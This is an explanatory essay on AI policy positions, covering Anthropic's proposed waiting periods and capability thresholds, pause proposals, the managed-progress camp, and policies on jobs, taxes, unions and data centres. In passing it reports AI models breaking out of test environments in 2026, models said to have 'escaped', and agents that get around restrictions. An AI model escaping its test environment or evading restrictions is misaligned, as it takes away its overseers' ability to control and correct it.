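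Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait. According to Parekh, the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei said the period could get longer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

One difficulty is that safety research can also improve capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful for research. Regulators would need to decide whether such work counted as safety or capabilities research, and a company that wanted to move quickly would have a reason to describe as much of its research as possible as safety work.

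OpenAI, by contrast, said in September that building an automated AI researcher was one of its main goals, and that it was looking for ways to keep people involved in the process (*Building standards for the next phase of AI*). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They still thought it imperative to build smarter AI, and Parekh notes that they proposed no waiting period.

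### One laboratory under five rules

The practical differences are easier to see in an example. Suppose an American laboratory has just finished its most capable model and started selling it. It plans to begin training a larger one next month.

| Rule | Can it train the larger model? | Can it keep selling the current one? | Can the current model help design the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | No | Yes, if the model counts as a safe existing application | No |
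| Prohibition on superintelligence until conditions are met | Yes, unless the result would be a superintelligence | Yes | Yes, unless the aim is superintelligence |
| Six-month pause on the largest training runs | Not for six months | Yes | Yes |
| Pacing by capability thresholds | Yes, unless its safeguards fall behind | Yes, unless the government finds the risk unacceptable | Yes |
| Speed limit of 60 to 90 days | Yes | Yes | Not until the waiting period ends |

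The six-month pause would probably set the laboratory back by much less than six months. Its researchers could keep testing better methods on smaller models, then apply what they learned to the larger run. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects Anthropic's six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). MIRI's treaty would prevent much of this catching up by restricting research as well as training.

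Under the speed limit, the laboratory could begin training on schedule, but its staff would have to prepare the run without using their best model. Amodei wants both pacing and the speed limit, so the laboratory would also have to show that its safeguards had kept up.

The prohibition on superintelligence and the capability thresholds both require someone to judge how capable or dangerous a model is, possibly before it exists. Lifland thinks disputes over these judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing risk is still poor. The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computation companies can use for AI research, which is easier to measure. Amodei considered a similar limit in September but now favours thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer and not just for slowing down. However, a laboratory with poor safeguards might still pass a badly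 designed test.

### Would a slower pace be slow enough?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

AI's benefits are a strong reason not to ban it forever, but a weaker reason not to pause it, because a pause would only delay them. The danger from authoritarian states counts mainly against a pause that those states don't join. So Amodei's case against even an international pause depends mainly on his belief that developers can make AI safe while continuing to build it.

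The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how long development would need to slow to reduce the risk. Lifland says that reducing the risk to a very low level would probably require many years of slower development. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce it if companies used the time to improve alignment.

The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It cites MIRI's draft treaty as one possible deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The pause has no fixed term because its end depends on whether negotiations succeed or fail.

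The group still supports much of Amodei's proposed law, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It also likes the waiting period but considers it too short. Assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, its forecasters estimated how much later two milestones would arrive:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
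|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Häggström made a simpler calculation for the 14-day wait. He assumed that people would no longer be able to stop Anthropic's models after six more generations, and that nobody would make any progress during the waits. That gives 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he meant as a generous estimate. On the same assumptions, the legal waiting period would add between 360 and 540 days. The forecasters' figures are lower, probably in part because a company can keep doing research with its older models while it waits.

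Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, but he now thinks Amodei would slow only to 85 km/h. Häggström himself thinks the driver should stop. His comparison assumes that the edge is close and that driving more slowly doesn't help anyone see it. Amodei would dispute the second assumption, because he wants researchers to use the extra time to study their models and find the dangers.

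In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will make AI safe. This is a fair criticism of the second essay, since a company can follow good procedures and still lack a method that works. But the AI Futures Project can't demonstrate that the problem needs many years either. Until someone knows how long the problem will take to solve, there is a good case for ending restrictions when developers meet a safety standard rather than after a fixed number of days. Both the October 2025 prohibition and Amodei's thresholds have that advantage over his waiting period.

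### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, objects to companies having so much control over the process. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he thinks that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them if they became inconvenient.

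Karpf concentrates on the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors paid them as much as its engineers earn, they would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf expects the result to resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud.

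Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. In September, Amodei was already calling on governments to make other companies accept evaluators. His November proposals would give an agency the power to block training, and they address some of Karpf's other concerns. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says obeying the new rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. But compulsory evaluators wouldn't necessarily be independent. That would also depend on who chose them, who paid them and whether they could later work for the companies they had inspected.

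Karpf's worry fits the Trump administration's approach better. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as a call for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. According to Parekh, OpenAI's November proposal also named no government role or means of enforcement.

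A voluntary limit such as Anthropic's 14-day wait can still be useful before a law exists, because it may reveal practical problems that legislators would otherwise miss. But competition puts pressure on any company that limits itself. Amodei described six weeks as a "very substantial" delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from Anthropic's competitors too, and hasn't adopted that longer wait at Anthropic alone.

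### Competition with China

The same pressure exists between countries. For people who share the accelerationists' fear of China taking the lead, the size of America's lead limits how long the United States can safely slow down by itself. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is longer than the lead he describes, so for his plan to work, the United States would have to extend its lead or persuade China to slow down too. He wants to try both, and supports tighter controls on chip exports and talks with China on AI safety. In November he also welcomed a new hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other.

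Lifland notes that Amodei says little about international coordination in the second essay and seems to think a slowdown within the United States could be enough. If the AI Futures Project is right that safety will take many years, no realistic American lead over China would last long enough, and a deal with China becomes essential. Pausing before talks began might weaken the American bargaining position, but the group hopes it would show China that the United States was serious.

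Any such deal would depend on each side being able to check the other's compliance. Large training runs are difficult to hide because they need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Research into better training methods is much easier to hide, since a small team can do some of it with ordinary computers. If those methods improved enough, a country could build a dangerous model without exceeding the agreed limit on computation. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce for a few years than for the decades that MIRI thinks might be necessary.

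## Who wants AI progress to continue while society manages the change?

Many people want companies to keep developing more capable AI and public policy to steer its effects on people. This view, the managed-progress position, rules out a permanent ban but allows for pacing development or pausing it temporarily. Its supporters want stricter rules than accelerationists prefer, and they don't trust growth alone to help the people AI harms.

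Axios' *AI's reality road* described an early coalition of this kind in December 2023. The coalition included labour unions, large banks, the White House and philanthropists who had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. Axios cautioned that its members weren't necessarily neutral or moderate. Some wanted to limit the power of big technology companies, and others hoped to make money from AI safety.

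People also reach the position from very different beliefs about AI. Some expect it to change the economy over several decades, and others expect sudden upheaval.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think people and institutions will decide what it does to society, as they did with electricity and the internet, and that this will take a long time. They count those technologies as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor.

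Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations gradually change how they work. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but the later stages are slower. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they saw much benefit.

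Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

Even popular products may have little effect at first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now too old to be good evidence that adoption is still slow, but they illustrate how counting users can mislead.

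Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. They recommend early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting, and help for the people who defend computer networks. They oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, arguing that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and that if everyone relied on the same few models, a single flaw could affect them all. They also want stronger safety nets, and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

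Their case against drastic restrictions on AI development doesn't rule out many other laws. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, job losses and environmental damage.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) rejected the idea that they were AI sceptics. They said their expectations for AI's effect on jobs were at the aggressive end of economists' predictions. They also said that readers could accept their economic argument without their safety argument, which is that people can keep control of AI without first aligning it, and that keeping control doesn't seem particularly hard. The breakouts from test environments in the summer of 2026 count against the safety argument, at least as a description of how well companies control their models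 now.

Their view of recursive self-improvement has changed more. In the guide, they thought researchers were nowhere close to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the framework holds unless some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different. He still didn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

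In November, Kapoor and Narayanan started a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. It will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers written by AI agents. This doesn't contradict Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI research, because a model can save researchers a lot of time without being able to write a good paper alone.

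The argument from slow adoption works better for hospitals than for AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have built it. Narayanan acknowledged in his talk that AI researchers and software engineers were having to adapt before the lawyers and journalists he had been advising. If AI can greatly speed up its own development, a hospital's caution will delay the effects on its patients without slowing the work at AI companies.

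### Technoprogressivism

James Hughes is a sociologist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank he co-founded in 2004. He starts from nearly the opposite forecast. In IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, he writes that technoprogressives assume "rapid, discontinuous advancement" in new technologies.

Technoprogressives believe that people need both technological progress and democracy to free themselves from illness, poverty and unwanted work. A group of them set this out in a declaration in Paris in 2014. They think technology could also increase inequality and the risk of catastrophe unless governments regulate it well and make it available to everyone. Hughes therefore wants governments to invest heavily in new technology and share the benefits through taxes and universal services. He lists artificial general intelligence, AI that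 can do most things people can, among the projects that deserve a national effort like the space programme of the 1960s. Few others in the managed-progress camp are as keen on the technology.

Hughes also thinks the public deserves a say in how large language models operate and a share of the profits, because the models depend on the work of billions of people. He calls the European Union's rules a good start, but also wants governments to try owning the most powerful models or running them as public utilities. In a talk that IEET (2026) described in its May newsletter, he proposed "universal basic compute" to give everyone access to AI.

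He expects automation to make a universal basic income inevitable and would start with a small one that grows. He also supports stronger labour rights, which would bring a basic income sooner by giving employers another reason to automate.

Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, by contrast, rejects basic income and any policy that is neutral about whether people work, arguing that contributing to society is fundamental to human dignity. It recommends that governments help create new jobs where AI destroys them. Hughes could reply that he also supports training, job matching and large public projects. The two views would differ most if AI became better than people at nearly everything, because governments could then keep most people employed only by subsidising their jobs or reserving work for them.

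### Choosing AI that helps workers

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson don't want to wait and compensate people who lose their jobs. They want companies to build different kinds of AI in the first place, and made the case in a 2023 policy paper, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*

A new machine can take over a worker's tasks, which tends to reduce demand for that person's labour. It can also make the worker better at the remaining tasks or create new kinds of work. *The End of Work*, from the free-market think tank AEI, cites research by Autor and others that found roughly 60% of American workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. AEI takes this as grounds for optimism about future jobs.

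Acemoglu and Johnson are less confident that new work will arrive without help. In *Power and Progress*, their 2023 history of technology, they describe how early industrialisation in Britain made factory owners rich while most workers' wages barely rose for decades. Workers did much better later, when new industries needed more of them and they had gained political power. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that people choose the direction of technology, and that those with little power rarely have a say in it.

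They think current policy encourages the wrong choice. In 2020, Acemoglu and two co-authors estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a worker and a piece of software do the same job equally well, and each costs $50,000 a year before tax. At rates of 25% and 5%, the worker costs the employer $62,500 and the software $52,500. The employer saves $10,000 by replacing the worker, even though the company produces no more than before. Acemoglu calls this kind of replacement "so-so automation" because it removes jobs without making society much richer.

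Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would narrow the gap between the two tax rates and fund research into tools that help workers. They would also develop expertise within government, so that officials could advise public schools and hospitals on which systems to buy. Autor's favourite example is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with extra training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. He hopes AI could help many more people without a medical degree do work that now requires a doctor.

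But it may be hard to tell in advance whether an AI system will help workers or replace them. A program that suggests diagnoses to a nurse today might make them without her next year, and a hospital could use the same frontier model for either purpose. Governments may therefore have more influence over how employers use AI than over what laboratories build. One advantage of equal tax rates is that officials don't need to predict which systems will help workers.

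Acemoglu also signed the 2023 pause letter. Someone who wants to redirect technology can reasonably want more time to do it.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He shares the accelerationists' view that most technology has been very good for people. But he thinks some inventions make it easier to attack and others make it easier to defend, and he wants society to change the order in which they arrive by building the defensive ones faster.

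His examples include vaccines and air filters that stop the spread of disease, more secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. He prefers these to central control because he fears both that AI might escape human control and that a government might use that danger as a reason to take permanent control of everyone else. Better defences would reduce the first danger without giving anyone the power to cause the second.

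Narayanan and Kapoor recommend some of the same measures, such as encouraging defenders to adopt AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes their view of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that if AI is unprecedented, it is even more important not to slow defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

Buterin's plan depends on separating defence from attack, but some technologies serve both. A model that finds flaws in software helps the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. Which side gains more depends partly on whether engineers can repair flaws as quickly as AI finds them. It is also unclear what would count as a defence against a superintelligence that could find weaknesses people had never considered.

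Buterin seems to recognise this. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, in case other measures weren't enough. In November 2026, he also defended the idea of leading companies unilaterally stopping frontier development. Defensive accelerationism belongs within managed progress, but its founder's own support for continued frontier development is now very conditional.

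### How much should anyone steer?

The writer Virginia Postrel described an older version of this disagreement in her 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. The people she called dynamists want progress to come from many separate experiments, under general rules that let people learn from mistakes. Technocrats also want progress, but they want experts to decide where it leads and keep it on course. Postrel, a dynamist herself, grouped technocrats with reactionaries, who want to stop or reverse change, because both try to control the future.

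Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, applied the contrast to AI in 2025. She takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but noticed that many popular safety proposals, such as strict limits on who can develop powerful models, would concentrate control. She urged people worried about AI to look for safety measures that dynamists could support, including more transparency from companies. In another essay that year, she described "adaptation buffers", the usual delay between a frontier model first gaining a dangerous ability and cheaper models gaining it. Society can use that time to prepare without deciding who may build AI, but this works only if the first companies to reach the ability don't misuse it or lose control of it.

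The managed-progress camp is split in the same way. Suppose a new AI system can do most of the diagnostic work in a clinic. A dynamist would let different clinics try it in different ways, publish the results and make clinics pay for harm they cause. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would want public hospitals to favour versions that make nurses more skilled. Hughes would be more willing to accept the job losses, as long as everyone had an income and free healthcare.

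Kapoor and colleagues are closer to the dynamists. They criticise "technological determinists", who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, but they also criticise people who treat today's professions and regulations as fixed. For example, they agree that AI may not cure most diseases soon because clinical trials take years, but they ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They see resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as protecting the status quo for its own sake.

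A dynamist approach works best when mistakes are small and people can see them. If one clinic's system performs badly, others can avoid it. But some effects appear only after many people have made the same choice. A single clinic can't see, for example, whether the country is losing the jobs in which young doctors train. The case for stronger steering is better for effects like this and for mistakes that can't be undone.

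### The border with critical AI scholars

Critical AI scholars study how AI affects power, labour and inequality, and many doubt companies' claims about it. They include Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute; her colleague Alex Hanna, a sociologist; and the linguist Emily Bender. They support many of the same rules as the managed-progress camp. In their reply to the pause letter, for example, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors called for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data. Unlike that camp, they don't accept that companies should go on building frontier AI.

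Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave an engineering reason for this in a 2024 paper. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to do, but a system meant to do everything for everyone has no such specification, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people can still test each use of a general model, as hospitals could have done with Epic's tool. Such testing works when a company sells a model for a known purpose, but much less well when millions of people use it for whatever they like.

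Rejecting a whole kind of AI doesn't by itself put a critic outside the managed-progress camp, because a person can want to ban one use of AI and still want the technology to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, have opposed systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether to release them from jail.

Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, quote a passage from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* that calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". Both groups, they argue, believe that AI is inevitable, will be autonomous and powerful, and will benefit humanity if people handle it well. The comparison doesn't fit Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the idea that AI has a will of its own or that its future is fixed. It also fits many AI safety researchers poorly, since people who campaign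 for a ban evidently don't think AI is inevitable.

In the same passages, Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent. Bender and colleagues also recommend an article by Eryk Salvaggio that disputes the claim that OpenAI's models "escaped". Their objection to the language is reasonable, but a company that loses control of its software has a safety problem whatever people call it.

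Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, is harder to classify. She calls herself a tech optimist up to the point where she has to explain AI's dark side. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) reports that 70% of people in a survey by her institute thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI. She praises people who sue AI companies and march against data centres, and wants the public to have a say in how AI develops. Whether she belongs in the managed-progress camp depends on what she would want if the public opposed further AI development.

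### The border with "safer AI"

Other groups want progress to continue and accept some safety measures, but pay much less attention to social policy. One example is the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation. In the center's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Daniel Castro argues that nobody has an empirical basis for putting a number on the chance of human extinction, which Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had put above 10% within a decade.

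Castro acknowledges AI's risks, including fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation and agents that get around restrictions, and wants investment in testing, monitoring and security. He also argues that more capable AI would give researchers better tools for making AI safe.

These measures would meet only a small part of the second commitment. A bank could run a secure, well-tested model that followed every instruction and still use it to replace half its staff. Nothing in Castro's list of remedies would help the workers who lost their jobs. Someone who supports his programme belongs in the managed-progress camp only if they also want public policy to address the effects of safe AI on people.

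### Would management come too late?

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there may be very little time. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* his estimate of a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. A new welfare programme could easily take longer than that to pass and set up.

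Not everyone expects very rapid AI progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an explosion in AI progress would produce systems more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that a serious plan was needed either way.

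Erdil's one in five chance is far too high for anyone to rely entirely on gradual adaptation, but it also leaves a four in five chance that society will have more time. In that case, a government that had neglected workers because it expected the world to change suddenly would have made a serious mistake.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) makes a similar argument about jobs. AI might eliminate them, change them gradually, create new ones or do all of these at once, and Tawil thinks the case for starting to act doesn't depend on knowing which. A government can prepare unemployment support before it knows how many people will need it. The British experience that Acemoglu and Johnson describe is also a reason not to wait for proof, because people who live through decades of low wages get little comfort from knowing that their grandchildren will be better off.

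People with very different forecasts can already agree on some of these preparations. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor shared many near-term policy priorities with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving quickly. Both sides also expected that, until at least 2029, AI would remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability. That agreement looks less secure now that Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence in 2027.

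### Does it legitimise the companies?

The education technology writer Audrey Watters (2026) objects to calling AI normal at all. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, she argues that the phrase makes AI seem like the next step in a story of inevitable progress and hides the people who decide what to build. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers learn to satisfy those in power because they can't work without their support.

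Noble's best-known case was the automation of machine tools in American factories after the Second World War. One method recorded the movements of a skilled machinist and played them back. Another, numerical control, let managers and engineers program the machines away from the shop floor. The US Air Force paid for numerical control, and companies adopted it partly because it gave managers more control over the work. The case supports Watters's claim that power shapes technology. It also supports Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, because the first method relied more on workers' skills, and different public funding might have helped it succeed.

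Critics could also point to companies that welcome efforts to manage the change. IEET's newsletter noted in May 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for a basic income. A company might prefer a basic income to rules on its products, especially if taxpayers covered much of the cost. Axios suggested in 2023 that the middle-road coalition could reduce pressure on Congress to regulate AI.

The objection is strongest against plans that only compensate people afterwards, because those leave companies free to decide what everyone else must adapt to. It is much weaker against public ownership or breaking up monopolies, both of which Hughes supports. Watters might still say these plans assume the technology should exist. The managed-progress camp does assume that about AI in general, and its members have to defend the assumption by pointing to benefits people actually receive.

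### Does it ignore catastrophe?

Resilience is a good plan for shocks that society can recover from, such as a cyberattack on a power grid. But society can't recover from extinction or from permanently losing control to a superintelligence, so people who fear those outcomes will want to prevent them, even if that requires major sacrifices.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that estimates of such risks are too subjective to guide policy. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no reliable model of how the disaster would happen, so their numbers often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. They prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

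That standard counts against one of their own recommendations. They want governments to cautiously encourage open releases of AI models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also say governments should be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. By their own reasoning, there is a good case for keeping the most capable models closed until researchers understand them better.

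People who want managed progress can also support stronger protection than Narayanan and Kapoor want. Christiano thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he told Patel, China could steal a superintelligence, and competition would then prevent American companies from slowing down, even if their own models began to behave dangerously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. Someone who wants AI progress to continue for its benefits could accept a pause to improve security, because a disaster would destroy those benefits.

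## What policies on work, the environment and present harms does this position support?

Most policies that the managed-progress camp supports would do little to slow the development of AI, though some would slow its adoption. A law that keeps a driver in every automated truck, for example, delays the loss of driving jobs but doesn't stop a laboratory from training a better model. Restrictions on data centres are the main exception, because companies need them to train and run their models. Many people who back one of these policies belong to another camp or have no settled view about AI's future.

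### Is AI already costing people their jobs?

Call centres are a good place to look for early job losses, because chatbots can already answer many customers' questions. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

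The timing suggests that AI played a part but doesn't prove it, and the losses aren't universal. The Philippine industry association says its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). Companies may be moving work to cheaper countries even as total work shrinks.

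AI seems to put young workers at greater risk than their older colleagues. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations did much better. Employers may therefore have been hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff. If so, policies that discourage layoffs will miss many of the people affected, because they don't help graduates find a first job.

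These losses are still far smaller than some people have forecast. In the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Bernie Sanders quotes Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

### Income support

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes different policies for different degrees of job loss. Governments would start by collecting better data on the jobs AI is displacing. They would also help people stay in work through wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants and better job-matching services. If AI permanently reduced the demand for human labour, a significant part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support.

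Wage insurance pays people who have to take a job with lower pay. Suppose a call centre worker who earned $45,000 a year finds a new job at $35,000. Insurance that covered half the loss would pay her $5,000 a year, usually for a limited time. Unlike unemployment benefit, it goes only to people who have found work, which encourages unemployed people to accept a job quickly. The United States has tried this on a small scale for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade.

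Tax incentives against layoffs are less precise, because an employer can claim them for people it would have kept anyway. Amodei accepts this waste because he expects productivity gains from AI to offset it. Training grants work best when people can tell which jobs will last, but someone who trains for two years could find that AI has taken over much of the occupation by the time she qualifies.

A universal basic income would avoid the need to predict which jobs will last, but paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collected in 2025. Amodei suggests taxing the companies that benefit or raising the tax on capital gains, and he expects rapid economic growth to increase the revenue. But people could lose their jobs before that growth arrives, which is an argument for starting with a small payment, as James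 Hughes proposes.

Amodei also mentions universal capital accounts, which give people investments instead of a regular payment, so their income would rise with company profits even if wages fell. A 2025 law created a modest American version, in which the government deposits $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028. At a 4% return, that deposit earns $40 a year, while replacing a $40,000 salary would take $1 million. Accounts of this size can't help an adult who loses her job in the next few years.

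None of these payments would directly slow frontier AI, although high taxes on AI companies would leave them less money for chips. In late 2026, Amodei's ideas were still proposals. Anthropic had published a policy framework on job displacement alongside his essay and promised it substantial funding.

National programmes would also leave out many of the people affected. If an American company replaces a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the American government might collect more tax, but it has no obligation to share the money with the Filipino workers. The governments of poorer countries would have to support such workers with much less revenue.

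### Taxes on automation

A tax can pay for income support without changing how many people lose their jobs. If an employer would save $10,000 a year by replacing a worker with software, a 30% tax on the extra profit would still leave a gain of $7,000, so the employer would still have a reason to replace the worker. A $12,000 annual charge for automating the job would instead turn the saving into a $2,000 loss.

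In 2025, Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies. South Korea took a smaller step in 2017 by reducing a tax break for companies that invested in automation. A charge on each automated job would slow the adoption of AI more than a tax on profits would. It might also slow development a little, because AI companies would have fewer customers.

Deciding what to tax is difficult. An old company that dismisses 100 clerks has clearly automated their jobs, but a new competitor that never hired clerks has no dismissals to tax. Taxing only the old company would reward its competitor for employing fewer people. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson recommend narrowing the gap between taxes on labour and equipment, which would avoid this problem because both companies would pay the same rates.

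### What unions want

Unions generally want more control over how employers use AI and help for people who lose their jobs. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, is asking states to stop employers from using AI to watch workers and to require human oversight of AI decisions about health care (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*). The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and autonomous truck.

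Arthur Wheaton, who directs labour studies at a Cornell University centre, told Bomey that many unions will support technology if it comes with training and doesn't replace jobs. Acemoglu and his colleagues want something similar, but the Teamsters' demand goes further. A self-driving truck saves money mainly because nobody has to be paid to sit in it, so the rule would remove much of the reason to buy one.

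Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, objects that trucking is dangerous and bad for drivers' health. If automated trucks become safer than human drivers, a rule that discourages companies from buying them will lead to more deaths. The Teamsters can reply that the software could still do the driving with an operator on board. That would still make the road safer for other people, but it would not take the driver out of danger.

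### Electricity and water

American data centres used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Pew Research Center figures in the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. Pew reported a projection that this would rise 133% by 2030, to about 426 terawatt-hours. A utility may need to build power lines, substations and power plants to serve a large data centre, and state regulators decide which customers pay for them.

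If a utility spent $200 million on equipment for a data centre, the developer then cancelled the project, and 500,000 households had to cover the cost, each would pay $400. Under the Ratepayer Protection Act, regulators would have to consider requiring the customer to pay the full extra cost, including the cost of cancelling, and to provide a financial guarantee before construction starts. This would apply to new electricity agreements for sites that need at least 100 megawatts.

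Regulators could still reject the standard. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, explains that they would have a year to begin considering it and two years to reach a decision, with written reasons. The duty wouldn't apply where a state had already held similar proceedings, so the bill would have little effect in many of the places with the most data centres. But it would require regulators to consider the standard in states that had never done so.

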